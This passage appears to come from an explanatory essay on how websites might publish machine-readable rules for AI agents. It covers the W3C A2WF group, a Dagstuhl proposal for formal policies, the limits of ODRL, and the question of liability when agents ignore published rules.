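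It is hard to justify punishing an agent for breaking a rule it had no way to find. Amazon publishes its rules in English for customers and their lawyers, and a new agent may arrive at a small shop without knowing that the shop has rules for agents. W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026), the page of a group proposed in March, says that site operators can use files such as robots.txt to cover crawling, but have no machine-readable way to state whether an agent may fill in a form or place an order, or when a person must confirm. W3C, the main standards body for the Web, hosts the group without endorsing its work.

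Language models can read ordinary terms of service, but Antoine Zimmermann argued at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, that they are too prone to misreading and making things up. He wants sites to publish their rules in a formal language and in a predictable place, so that an agent can follow the rules of a site it knows nothing about. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues include his proposal in the seminar's report, *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*.

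One candidate is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties. It can express a rule such as "use this for at most ten hours". To check that rule, a program must know which entry in the site's data records the hours of use, and ODRL has no general way to make that connection. Parts of the standard exist only in English. A community group began defining the standard's exact meaning in 2021 and was still working on a draft at the time of the seminar.

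Writing rules in a formal language also doesn't remove the need for judgment. To encode the shop's limit of two consoles per customer, the programmer has to decide whether a customer is an account, a person or a household. A seminar working group concluded that any translation of a legal text into code is an interpretation of it. It suggested that legislators could publish the code as an annex to the law, so that satisfying the code would officially count as compliance. A shop could similarly promise not to punish any agent that followed its machine-readable rules, even if the English version was stricter. The shop would then bear the consequences of its drafting mistakes.

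Work on a common standard is at an early stage. The 2025 draft report of a W3C community group on autonomous agents lists policies and norms among the possible parts of a system of agents, but its two design patterns do not cover them. According to slides by Ciortea, Collier and colleagues (March 2026), the report's outline has a separate section on policies, norms and accountability.

Even a clear standard would not make agents read the rules. Many of the bots Kim and colleagues examined never opened robots.txt, although the file has had a fixed location for decades. Once a site has published a rule where any agent can find and interpret it, a developer whose agent never looks has little excuse, but the customer who sent the agent may still be excused because she had no reason to know the file existed.
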